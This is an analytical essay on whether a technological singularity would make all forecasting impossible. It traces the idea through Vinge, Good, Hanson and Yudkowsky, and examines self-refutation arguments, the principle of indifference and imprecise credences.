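# Can a singularity make all prediction impossible?

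## What was claimed about prediction and the singularity

The technological singularity is the hypothesised arrival of minds much more capable than human ones, and the rapid change that would follow. The new minds might be computer programs, people with enhanced brains, or networks that join the two. The transition is the period when they arrive, and the post-transition world is what comes after.

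Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term "singularity", at times held that nobody living before the singularity can know what lies after it. Taken without limit, this is the claim of total unpredictability, which says that no one before the singularity can forecast anything substantive about the world after it. A weaker claim, restricted unpredictability, says only that no one can forecast some specified class of facts, such as the exact actions of the new minds or the things they will invent.

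### How the word got its meaning

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* traces one precursor of the idea to the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" in nature and in human life, where a tiny difference decides a large outcome. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest alight. Maxwell thought that prediction becomes impossible for someone standing on the ridge between two valleys. Even so, the walker in this example knows that he will end up in one of the two valleys, though not which one.

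The modern use of "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose remark we know second-hand. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958), a friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they do now. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he gave no date. The remark does not concern prediction, though von Neumann himself liked to forecast. According to Ulam, most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct, but his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards turned out wrong.

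In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described how a singularity could come about. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he clearly thought the subject was open to forecasting. Researchers who use his phrase today also make forecasts. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade.

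The idea of the singularity as a barrier to prediction came from Vinge. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, with each adaptation tested in the real world, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between us and the lower animals. He described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

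Vinge's most quoted image, "an opaque wall across the future", comes from a passage about his own profession. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do. Vinge reported that they could once set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but that their most careful extrapolations now led to it in the near future. This is testimony of a sort, but it concerns an unusually demanding kind of forecast, because a novelist needs characters and scenes. Someone who cannot describe daily life after the singularity might still be able to predict something about the energy supply.

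Even in that paper, Vinge did not treat the future after the singularity as completely unpredictable. He listed human extinction as one possible result and expected that automation of roughly human ability would still have uses. He wrote of "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" and suggested improving them by thinking about minds that differ from ours in more than speed. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

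Two years later, in 1995, Vinge dropped the qualifications. He told Kevin Kelly of *Wired* that it is called the "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", according to Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet. He introduced this as a "very narrow" vision compared with the apocalyptic ones then in circulation. The only support he gave in the passage was a comparison with the rise of humans among the animals.

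Popular accounts often explain the word "singularity" by comparison with black holes, and they tend to get the physics wrong. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary from within which nothing, including light, can get out. General relativity still works there, so physicists can calculate what happens to a body that falls through, although no signal from inside will ever reach them. The theory breaks down at the singularity, deeper in. Because a horizon blocks observation but not calculation, it is a poor metaphor for a future about which nobody can calculate anything. Vinge's 1993 paper does not use the comparison. In 1998 he explained his choice of word by referring to general relativity, but he meant the point at which a simple model stops working "and some more complicated description is necessary". If such a description is necessary, presumably one may exist, and the metaphor by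 itself does not show that humans could never have it. Vinge added that he did not mean that anything becomes infinite. Whether runaway growth in the mathematical sense would end prediction is a separate question.

### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test any one part of it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

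One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that the word "singularity" stood for at least three things. Verticality is technological progress so fast that its curve looks nearly vertical. Superintelligence is the creation of minds that far exceed ours. Unpredictability is a very strong claim, that we cannot know what comes afterwards, not just that we know little about it. Bostrom pointed out that the first two could come true without the third, which he doubted. As a counterexample, he predicted that a superintelligence would probably send a wave of colonisation outward through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also distinguished prediction from imagination. We might work out a good deal about how posthumans would behave while having no idea what it would be like to be one.

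Hanson objected partly to the effect of the word "unknowable", which he wrote had become a mental block that kept many capable people from thinking past a certain point. He borrowed a comparison from Anders Sandberg, another participant, who had likened the phrase to a believer's appeal to the will of God, because both stop inquiry. Hanson proposed the image of a fog instead of a wall. He agreed that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat, but he saw no sharp line where vision ends, only the gradual fading with distance that there has always been. Discouraging inquiry does not make the strong claim false, but it does mean that anyone who makes the claim owes an argument for it, because people who wrongly accept it will not try to look further ahead.

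Vinge noticed that these critics mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas his critics in earlier years had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He reduced his position to the statements that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the claim and said it was still very credible.

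Vinge's intuition still supported the strong version, though he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher ones in a general way, if slowly. In the same reply, he said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman is no deeper than a person and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. He found that creature "fairly imaginable". He also said that if the transition is slow, speculating about superhumans is a matter of life and death, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all such speculation is worthless.

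He attached a short 1996 essay to the reply. It is two-sided in the same way, since he wrote that the post-human era is "in a sense" beyond human knowing but that the past gives hints of it. He described a world of networked minds that merge and divide, in which the losers of a competition survive as contributors to the winners' solutions, much as bacteria exchange genes. He called this one "possible flavor of unknowability", adding a *sic* and a smile after the phrase.

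In the open discussion that followed, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity*, an email of 7 September, that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. He thought the remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, in his view, would accept that a billion years of further progress might produce a world we find very difficult to envision, but Vinge expected the same within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

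In Finney, Hanson and colleagues' *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), which preserves part of the correspondence, Hal Finney discussed the popular analogy that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. He granted that insects understand nothing about people, but noted that they don't understand anything else either. He argued that the fair test is whether the model of the world built into an insect's behaviour works as well on humans as on other things. It often does. For example, a butterfly that flees large animals is right to flee a person with a net. By the same analogy, humans might get a few simple things right about posthumans and miss nearly everything else. Finney's argument does not establish which things we would get right, but it undermines the inference from "we are like insects to them" to "we can predict nothing".

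In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998) repeated the two statements and added that they leave the form of the post-human environment entirely unspecified. He then ranked some scenarios by likelihood, though he called this foolish. A very fast takeoff from finely distributed computer systems came first. A failure to master software complexity, and so no singularity at all, came second. He wasn't retracting "unknowable" by doing this, because he ranked only ways the transition might happen, or fail to happen, and a believer in total unpredictability can consistently do that. The scenario with the bacteria is better evidence against Vinge. Hanson gave up and concluded in the *Selected posts* that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

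### Three schools, and a later interview

The confusion Hanson ran into had not cleared up nine years later, when Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field into three schools of thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had been one of the thirteen commentators. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |
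| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will differ in kind from the past | The future after that point is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a positive feedback cycle | The cycle runs away and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by predicting anything about that period. They also contradict the strong Intelligence Explosion claim by assuming that progress continues at its old pace. The strong Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon claims conflict too, because saying that superintelligence will improve quickly until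 it nears physical limits is a forecast about what smarter-than-human minds will achieve. So nobody can use the smooth curves to argue that a singularity is near, the feedback cycle to argue that it will be overwhelming, and also claim that nothing about it is predictable, without weakening at least some of these claims.

Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the Event Horizon school and credited him with coining the word "singularity", though von Neumann had used it earlier. The argument Yudkowsky listed for the school's strong claim is that one must be as smart as a mind to know what it will do, just as one must play chess at Deep Blue's level to know its moves. That argument needs separate treatment. The strong claim fits what Vinge said in the *Wired* interview better than it fits his 1998 replies.

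*Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, contains a 2008 interview in which he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He then added an important qualification. If the transition takes years, people may become smarter along the way, and the unintelligibility may be a moot point. He recalled a 1982 conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything except the word. Moravec intended to "ride that curve", so to him the change would look smooth. On this account, the barrier depends on where the observer stands, and the version worth testing concerns what unenhanced people can foresee from before the transition.

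### What counts as a forecast

A forecast here means a claim about the future with a probability, a range or a ranking attached, and it need not be certain. Good gave a probability ("more probable than not"), while Vinge gave a range (2005 to 2030) and a ranking (his list of September 1998). When a probability expresses how strongly a person believes a claim, philosophers call it a credence, which runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

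Forecasts also differ in how detailed they are. "Large-scale computing will still consume energy" is a coarse forecast, while a description of the machines that do the computing is a detailed one. Failure to predict the machines is no evidence of failure to predict that computing will consume energy. A mechanism-level forecast relies on a single process or constraint, such as competition or a physical limit, and doesn't need a full picture of the world.

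Many forecasts about the singularity are conditional. They give the probability of B if A happens, written P(B given A). Suppose a person gives a credence of 0.1 to a singularity this century and, if one occurs, 0.8 to expansion into space afterwards. Her credence in both together is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. This is low because she doubts there will be a singularity, but she can still hold the 0.8 credence in expansion if there is one. Vinge gave a looser example in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he said that the singularity is not at all a sure thing but is the most likely scenario that does not involve catastrophe, which someone who expected catastrophe could also accept.

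Prediction is also different from understanding, though Vinge's wording shifts between them: "unknowable" in 1995, "less understandable" in 1998, "unintelligibility" in 2008. Finney's butterfly predicts a human's behaviour roughly correctly without understanding any of it. We understand the physics of Maxwell's rock on a ridge but still can't predict its path. An argument that we won't understand posthuman minds therefore needs a further step to support any conclusion about forecasts.

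With these distinctions in hand, the claims in circulation form a ladder, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The post-transition world is harder to predict than an equally distant future would be without a singularity. Hanson's thickening fog amounts to this.
2. Familiar methods, such as extending past trends, stop working across the transition, and forecasts need some other basis. This is the natural reading of Vinge's failing model.
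3. Nobody before the transition can forecast certain named kinds of fact, such as exact actions or inventions. This is restricted unpredictability.
4. Nobody can forecast any detail of the post-transition world, though some coarse forecasts remain possible.
5. Nobody can forecast anything substantive about it, coarse or detailed, conditional or not. This is total unpredictability, and "completely unknowable" means this if it means what it says.

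The word "substantive" excludes empty truths, such as that the new minds will either leave the Earth or stay on it. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. For example, a proof that we cannot foresee a particular invention would establish an instance of the third claim but give no support to the fifth. One sound coarse forecast is enough to refute the fifth claim, but it does not refute the other four.

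## Whether the total claim refutes itself

Stated exactly, total unpredictability is the claim that, for every substantive claim p about the post-transition world, no one before the transition can have a warranted credence in p. A credence is warranted when the person's evidence and reasoning support it. A lucky guess doesn't count, and neither does the range from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. Write W(x, p) for "x can have a warranted credence in p", where x is anyone who lives before the transition and p is any substantive claim about the world after it. The claim is then:

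for all x and all p, not W(x, p).

"Anyone before the transition" includes people who will live a week before it, with whatever they have learned by then. The claim rules out conditional forecasts, but not guesses about when the transition will come.

People have long been suspicious of the claim that nobody can know anything about a subject, because anyone who makes it seems to know at least one thing about that subject.

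### The charge

The suspicion becomes an argument once we ask why anyone would believe in total unpredictability.

1. A person who asserts total unpredictability, and is not merely guessing, has a reason for it.
2. The usual reason is that minds much more capable than ours will exist after the transition, that they will act, and that their acts will change the world in ways nobody now can follow.
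3. Each part of this reason is a substantive claim about the post-transition world.
4. A reason supports a conclusion only for someone who has a warranted credence in the reason itself.
5. So anyone whom this reason supports has a warranted credence in a substantive claim about the post-transition world.
6. If total unpredictability is true, nobody can have one.
7. So either this reason supports nobody, or total unpredictability is false.

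The second step describes how people really argue. Vinge, for example, made forecasts about what follows the singularity in his 1998 reply to critics. He apologised that several of his points in favour of unknowability "depend on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like", in particular on analogies with distributed computer systems. He thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. He also recalled his earlier suggestion that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if a human can state it and objectively measure its success.

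It is hard to see how he could have avoided them, because ordinary claims of unpredictability also rest on predictions. We are confident that nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers because we can predict so much else about the draw, including that a machine will mix the balls thoroughly before releasing any.

### Contradiction, or a claim nobody can support

The seventh step offers two alternatives, only one of which is that the claim is false. In 1964 the philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed the ways a statement can undermine itself, and Brandon (1982) clearly explains his distinctions in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*. If a man shouts "I am not shouting anything", his shouting makes the words false, though they would have been true if he had written them down in silence. Mackie called this pragmatic self-refutation.

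"John knows that John knows nothing" is a worse case. Whatever John knows is true, so if he knows this, he knows nothing, which contradicts his knowing this. John therefore cannot know that he knows nothing, although he may well know nothing. Mackie counted this as absolute self-refutation. The historian of philosophy Luca Castagnoli, in *«Everything is True», «Everything is False»*, prefers to call such cases plain self-contradictions.

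Mackie's operational self-refutation depends on what people commit themselves to when they seriously assert anything. Asserting something requires thinking, so Descartes could never coherently assert that he was not thinking. But Brandon points out that "Descartes is not thinking" is true today, and we can say so.

Total unpredictability is not a contradiction of John's kind. John's supposed knowledge is one of the things he is supposed to lack, whereas total unpredictability is, at least on its face, a claim about people before the transition and not about the world after it. Also, what someone knows must be true, but what they have a warranted credence in may be false. A careful forecaster, for example, may give a 90 per cent chance of rain on a day that stays dry. The claim could therefore be true. But anyone who successfully supports it by describing the new minds is a counterexample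 to it. This is closest to Descartes's position, except that Descartes would refute himself by asserting anything at all, while the believer in total unpredictability does so only by using this argument.

This result is limited, but ancient philosophers wanted no more from such arguments. According to *Ancient Self-refutation* (2011), a review of Castagnoli's later book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, they aimed to show that an opponent could not consistently hold and defend a thesis, and they left open whether it was true. Castagnoli also proposes that, to be fair, the critic may use only assumptions that the defender has granted or must grant because of the thesis. The charge above meets this standard against anyone whose argument relies on smarter minds. It does not apply to a defender who can do without that argument, or who can use it without being committed to its premises.

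### "The claim is about forecasters"

One defence is that the claim of total unpredictability describes us and the limits of our evidence, rather than the later world. In the same way, someone who says they can't see into a room hasn't described the furniture in it.

Philosophers of religion have had a similar dispute over whether anyone can call God ineffable, meaning beyond all description. *Ineffability* (Alston, 1956) presents it as a dialogue. Philologos objects that "ineffable" is itself a description, so calling God ineffable is like saying in English that you can't speak English. Mysticus answers that he isn't describing God, only denying that any description applies. Philologos replies that if "ineffable" is an exception, Mysticus should say so explicitly. He also objects that a speaker must be able to say which thing he is calling ineffable, and any phrase that identifies it will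 tell us something about it, or at least where to look for more.

The first complaint is weaker against the defender of total unpredictability than against Mysticus, because forecasters and the world they forecast really are two subjects. Moving up a level removes any formal contradiction, but it gives no reason to believe the claim. Suppose the defender relies only on facts about our evidence, such as that all of it comes from a world run by humans. All of it also comes from the past, and we still forecast next year. To show that the transition is a special barrier, he has to explain what happens there to break the connection between our evidence and what comes later, and any such explanation describes the later world. Without that explanation, his argument applies just as well to next year and becomes a general doubt about learning from experience, which doesn't depend on the singularity.

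### "Definitions are not forecasts"

Another defence is that the transition is defined as the arrival of much more capable minds, followed by rapid change. Saying that the transition will bring these things restates the definition and isn't a forecast, any more than it is a forecast to say that the winner of the next election will have won it.

The defender is partly right. "Much more capable minds will have arrived" is trivially true of a world defined by their arrival, so it is not a substantive claim. The charge therefore does not apply to the first premise of the usual argument, or perhaps to the premise that the world changes. But the definition does not include the most important premise, that people before the transition can follow none of the change. To derive that from the arrival of more capable minds, the defender needs a further principle, for instance that a lesser mind can never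 foresee anything about what a much greater one does. If he bases this principle on goldfish and people, it covers the new minds only if they will be to us as we are to goldfish, which is a substantive claim about them.

He could add the missing premise to the definition, so that "singularity" means an event beyond which nobody can forecast anything. Total unpredictability would then be true by definition, but he would still need the old argument to show that the arrival of smarter minds will be a singularity in that sense. Bostrom noticed in 1998 that this makes part of the debate a dispute about words. If progress became nearly vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could still forecast some of what followed, we could say either that no singularity had occurred or that one had occurred and Vinge had been wrong about its nature.

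The philosopher John Hick made a similar exemption when he held that the ultimate reality behind all religions is ineffable. He allowed "formal" descriptions of it, which do not tell us what it is like in itself, such as that people can refer to it. Gäb, in *The paradox of ineffability*, objects that Hick gives no reason for the exemption except that it removes the paradox. He adds that "ineffable" would not qualify as formal anyway, since it is meant to set this reality apart from everything else. "Much more capable than humans" has the same difficulty, because anyone who expects a world that fits the description should also expect that somebody there will be able to solve most intellectual problems that humans can solve. This prediction has content, even though it follows more or less from the definition.

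### "The argument discards its own premises"

The most ingenious defence is to deny having believed the premises. The defender borrows them from forecasters, shows that they imply nobody can forecast anything, and then discards them. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century, described his own practice this way. Encyclopedia.com's *Sextus Empiricus* recounts the image of a man who climbs to a high place and then kicks the ladder down.

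The defence is a reductio ad absurdum, a valid form of argument in which one assumes something, derives a contradiction and rejects the assumption. Let q stand for the premises about smarter minds, and grant the defender that if q is true, nobody before the transition can know anything substantive about the world after it. (The argument is put in terms of knowledge because the logic is simpler than with warranted credence.) Suppose somebody before the transition knows q. Then q is true, so nobody before the transition knows anything substantive about the world after it. But q is itself a substantive claim about that world, so nobody before the transition knows q, which contradicts the supposition. Hence nobody before the transition knows q.

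The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that people can't know q. It doesn't rule out the forecast that large-scale computing will still consume energy, which rests on physics and not on any view about what the new minds will do. To reach the total claim, the defender must add that if people could know anything about the later world, they could know q. That might hold for some forecasts, such as those about what a particular superintelligence wants, but I see no obvious reason why it should hold for all of them.

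A reductio also leaves open which assumption to reject. The defender rejects the possibility of forecasting, but a critic can equally well reject the inference from "smarter minds will act" to "nobody can know anything about their world", which has little support beyond the comparison with goldfish.

Sextus's opponents raised a dilemma about his argument against the existence of proof. If the argument is not a proof, nobody need accept it, and if it is one, then proof exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* distinguishes between endorsing an argument's conclusion and using the argument to counterbalance one on the other side. Sextus could escape the dilemma by doing the second, because he wanted his readers to suspend judgement. Someone who wants readers to accept that forecasting is impossible can't escape this way, because they have to endorse the conclusion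 and need the argument to still hold once it is accepted.

### Not knowing, and being unable to know

According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sextus thought that an inquirer can discover the truth, deny that it can be discovered, or find the reasons balanced and keep looking. He placed himself in the third group and criticised the philosophers of Plato's Academy for asserting that nobody can discover the truth.

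Bostrom uses "unpredictability" for the stronger claim, "that such knowledge cannot be had", which needs different evidence from the claim that we lack it. Showing that all existing forecasts are inadequate is enough to establish that we lack the knowledge, but showing that nobody can have it also requires ruling out every method that anyone will devise before the transition, perhaps with the help of machines that fall short of superintelligence. A long run of failures is some evidence of impossibility, but weak evidence when few people have tried.

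Even suspending judgement requires thought. On the philosopher Jonathan Barnes's account, which the encyclopedia uses, a person is sceptical about a proposition only if she has considered it and believes neither it nor its negation. She must also have weighed arguments on both sides, so finding a flaw in one argument is not enough. Somebody who has never thought about energy use after the transition has no belief about it, but is not a sceptic about it either.

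### From "some" to "none"

Much of the appeal of total unpredictability comes from a confusion between three statements:

- There are facts about the post-transition world that nobody can predict.
- For each forecaster, there are facts about it that she cannot predict.
- Nobody can predict any fact about it.

In a simple case, there are only two forecasters and two facts. A physicist can predict the later world's energy use but not its government, and a political scientist can predict its government but not its energy use. The second statement is true in this case, and the other two are false. If there is also a third fact that neither can predict, such as the design of a particular machine, the first statement becomes true as well, but the third is still false.

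The move from "some things can't be predicted" to "nothing can be predicted" usually depends on an ambiguous middle step. People argue that we can't foresee what the new minds will invent, so the post-human future is unpredictable, so nobody can predict anything about it. "The future is unpredictable" can mean that some things about the future are unpredictable or that everything about it is. Readers accept the sentence in the first sense, then draw a conclusion that follows only from the second.

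Brandon found a similar error in the work of the legal philosopher John Finnis, who argued that nobody can coherently deny that truth is worth pursuing, because anyone who seriously asserts something shows a concern for its truth. Brandon replied that the speaker shows a concern for at least one truth, while Finnis needed a concern for all of them, a difference that was easy to miss because Finnis used the abstract noun "truth".

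A more serious argument for moving from "some" to "none" is that everything in a society is connected, so an invention that nobody foresaw might upset any other forecast. But this shows only that any given forecast might fail, which is compatible with many of them succeeding. Nobody can follow the path of one molecule in a gas, yet the pressure that the molecules together exert on the container is easy to predict. A fact about the post-transition world could be unpredictable like the path or predictable like the pressure, and claiming that every such fact is unpredictable assumes a good deal about how that world works.

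### Wordings that hold together

The most modest coherent version of the claim is that nobody has yet made a warranted forecast about the world after the transition. This may be false, and one such forecast would refute it, but a person can believe it and argue for it without undermining her own position.

Another reading is that there are facts about that world which nobody before the transition can forecast. Gäb resolves the paradox of ineffability similarly, by reading "God is ineffable" as the claim that some propositions about God are ineffable. To the objection that mystics mean all of them, he answers that mystics would then have to keep silent, and they never have. Vinge did not keep silent about the world after the transition either. Gäb also separates propositions that a language lacks the words for from propositions that human minds lack the concepts to grasp. Ancient Greek had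 no way to say that your computer has just crashed, but an ancient Greek could have learned what it means. If some facts about the later world are beyond human concepts, then no unenhanced person can have a credence in them, warranted or not. This is a coherent and quite radical form of restricted unpredictability, and it leaves open how well we can forecast the facts we are able to describe.

The claim that nobody can forecast anything substantive about the post-transition world is coherent as a bare conjecture, but its defenders cannot support it by describing that world.

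A defender who wants to keep the argument from smarter minds can take Philologos's advice and state the exception openly. The claim then becomes that nobody can forecast anything about the post-transition world except that much more capable minds exist, act and change things. This avoids the charge of self-refutation, but the exception is hard to limit. If the new minds act on the physical world, and whatever acts on the physical world uses energy, then they use energy. To exclude that forecast, the defender has to deny that we are justified in applying the second premise to the new minds. He has to do the same for every other principle that leads from the facts he has allowed to one he has not.

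## What complete ignorance would mean for probabilities and decisions

Someone who accepts, even as a conjecture, that nothing after a singularity can be predicted will struggle to find a state of belief that contains no forecast. She can't believe or disbelieve that humans will be extinct, for example, since either would be a forecast. She can say "I don't know", but to make plans she also needs some way to compare what she doesn't know with the things she does have opinions about.

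### Equal probabilities

Michael Nielsen, a physicist commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, proposed that an event is predictable if we don't assign equal probabilities to all the possible futures, even if we can't be certain which will happen. For example, nobody could be sure before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favoured Clinton, so the election was not completely unpredictable. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by superintelligent machines, because we can at least try to rule out some possibilities.

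The test suggests that a person with no forecast would give every possible future the same probability. This follows from the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this principle, if we have no reason to think one outcome is more likely than another, we should give them equal probabilities. If we know nothing about a coin, for example, we should give heads a probability of 1/2, which seems sensible.

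For the post-transition world, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we list two outcomes, extinction and survival, each gets a probability of 1/2. If we instead list three (humans are extinct, humans survive and govern themselves, humans survive under the government of the new minds), extinction gets 1/3 and survival gets 2/3. Survival is then partly predictable by Nielsen's test, even though we have only split it into two outcomes and learned nothing new.

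One could reply that the principle applies only to natural divisions, not contrived ones. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, accepts that the problem would be merely theoretical if we could always tell which were which. But Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, uses an old puzzle in which neither division is more natural than the other. A glass holds a mixture of water and wine, and all we know is that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our probability evenly over that ratio, there is a 2/3 chance that the glass holds more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread our probability evenly over that ratio instead, the chance is 1/3. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns each description into the other, so any reason for preferring one is equally a reason for preferring the other.

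The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. Suppose all we know about a post-transition economy is that it grows at a steady rate, with a doubling time between half a year and two years. The probability that it doubles in less than a year is 1/3 if we spread our belief evenly over doubling times, and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over the number of doublings per year.

Assigning equal probabilities also commits a person to some very confident forecasts. Suppose someone with no evidence about the later world describes it by 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has money and whether anybody lives on Mars. If she gives equal probability to every combination of answers, she treats each feature as an independent toss of a fair coin, and she must be about 96 per cent confident that between 40 and 60 of the answers are yes. If she instead gives equal probability to each possible number of yes answers,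 from 0 to 100, her confidence in the same forecast is about 21 per cent.

Having many outcomes creates a further problem. If we can list a million possible forms of government, each gets a probability of one in a million, so our supposedly ignorant person is almost certain that any particular one will not occur. Norton objects that this very low probability is also right for a possibility that the evidence strongly counts against. Someone who sees only the number can't tell whether there was strong evidence or none.

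### Why no probability function will do

Norton blames these puzzles on the assumption that the ignorant person's beliefs must be probabilities, not on the principle of indifference. He considers the principle close to a platitude, because beliefs need reasons, so we should not believe one possibility more than another unless our reasons for them differ.

His argument needs only three outcomes, A, B and C, exactly one of which will happen. A completely ignorant person believes each to the same degree, I. If we regroup them into two outcomes, "A" and "B or C", she is just as ignorant about these, so she believes them equally. A is the same claim as before, so she still believes it to degree I. She therefore also believes "B or C" to degree I, as much as she believes B alone.

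Probabilities can't work like this. The probability that one of two exclusive outcomes happens is the sum of their separate probabilities, so "B or C" would have to be both as probable as B and twice as probable. That is possible only if B has probability zero. But if A, B and C all had probability zero, they could not add up to 1, as the probabilities of a full list of outcomes must. Zero would also be a bad way to express ignorance because, as Norton notes, someone who gives a claim zero probability and updates by the usual rule can never raise it, whatever she learns.

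He also reaches this conclusion with a story about a code. You expect a message about land and sea, and your code book lists every logical combination of the two. Then you learn that you had the wrong book, and that in the right one each code number stands for the negation of what you thought. If you really know nothing, this doesn't change how strongly you believe each message that could be either true or false. So you must believe every such claim exactly as much as its negation, which means giving each a probability of 1/2. That is impossible, because the probabilities of "land and sea" and "land but no sea" would then add up to a probability of 1 for land, which must also be 1/2.

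The argument applies only to complete ignorance. Someone who knows enough to pick out the right division of the outcomes can consistently give them equal probabilities, but Norton would call her only partly ignorant. The argument still rules out Nielsen's equal probabilities as a description of what a believer in total unpredictability has in mind. Norton proposes that such a believer gives the same non-numerical degree of belief to every claim that logic leaves open. This accurately describes knowing nothing, but it is awkward for someone who has ordinary probabilities for other matters and wants to combine them with this degree of belief.

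### A credence from 0 to 1

Imprecise credences make that combination easier. They represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, each of which assigns exact probabilities, and she accepts only what holds under every function in the set. If the functions give human extinction probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.4, that range is her credence. In the extreme case, the set includes every possible probability function and the range runs from 0 to 1. The statistician Peter Walley, who set out a general theory of imprecise probabilities in 1991, called this case vacuous.

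A vacuous credence, which is the full range from 0 to 1, avoids the problems of equal probabilities. We assign that range to extinction however many outcomes we distinguish, and we assign it to the forecast that between 40 and 60 of the features hold. The range also isn't arbitrary, whereas someone who chooses 0.1 to 0.4 can be asked why she didn't choose 0.1 to 0.5.

A person can also be vacuous about the world after a singularity and definite about everything else. The woman described earlier in this report gives a credence of 0.1 to a singularity this century. Suppose that her credence in expansion into space, given a singularity, runs from 0 to 1. Her credence that both will happen then runs from 0 to 0.1. The upper limit comes entirely from her credence in a singularity, so she has still made no forecast of what one would lead to.

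Some probabilities can be compared even in complete ignorance. Every probability function makes "A and B" at most as probable as A, so the new minds are no more likely to settle Mars and abolish money than they are to settle Mars. Although a ranking counts as a forecast, this one follows from logic alone and would hold whatever the later world was like, so a defender of total unpredictability can accept it. It is still a useful check on people who find a scenario more convincing the more detail it has.

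Total unpredictability can therefore be represented formally without contradiction, but a person who starts with a vacuous credence can't learn from ordinary evidence. Suppose a piece of evidence is nine times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Each member of the committee multiplies the odds on the claim by nine. Ten independent pieces of such evidence multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, which would persuade almost anybody. But a member who started at one in a trillion is now only at about a third of one per cent. Others started lower still, so the range remains 0 to 1 however much evidence arrives, unless something proves or refutes the claim outright.

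This matters most for people on the eve of the transition, whom the claim also covers. They might have spent ten years watching machines just short of superhuman ability, and have studied the machines' goals and how they behave when they compete. If these people began with vacuous credences and updated in this way, none of this evidence would change what they expect.

Hardly anyone who calls the future unknowable would hold a vacuous credence in every claim about the post-transition world. Consider the claim that one day after the transition the Sun still contains most of the mass in the solar system. Someone with a vacuous credence in this claim must take seriously a probability of one in a trillion that it is true. Most people who call the future unknowable would reply that they meant what the new minds will do, not where the Sun will be. But then they are making a forecast about the Sun,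 and they are claiming only restricted unpredictability.

If we ask about a year after the transition, or a century, or a million years, the range should widen, since the new minds have more time to do something about the Sun. It may become very wide. But it should be vacuous, reaching both 0 and 1, only if nothing she knows bears on the claim, and she would have to establish that separately for each claim. Possibilities that nobody has conceived are a good reason for a wide range, but they justify a vacuous one only if they might account for practically all of the probability. For some questions, such as whether the new minds will have anything like music, a nearly vacuous range may be about right.

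### What ignorance would do to choices

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that anyone convinced that the world after a singularity is totally unpredictable would see no point in steering the singularity towards a good outcome, because nobody could anticipate how anything we do now would affect that world.

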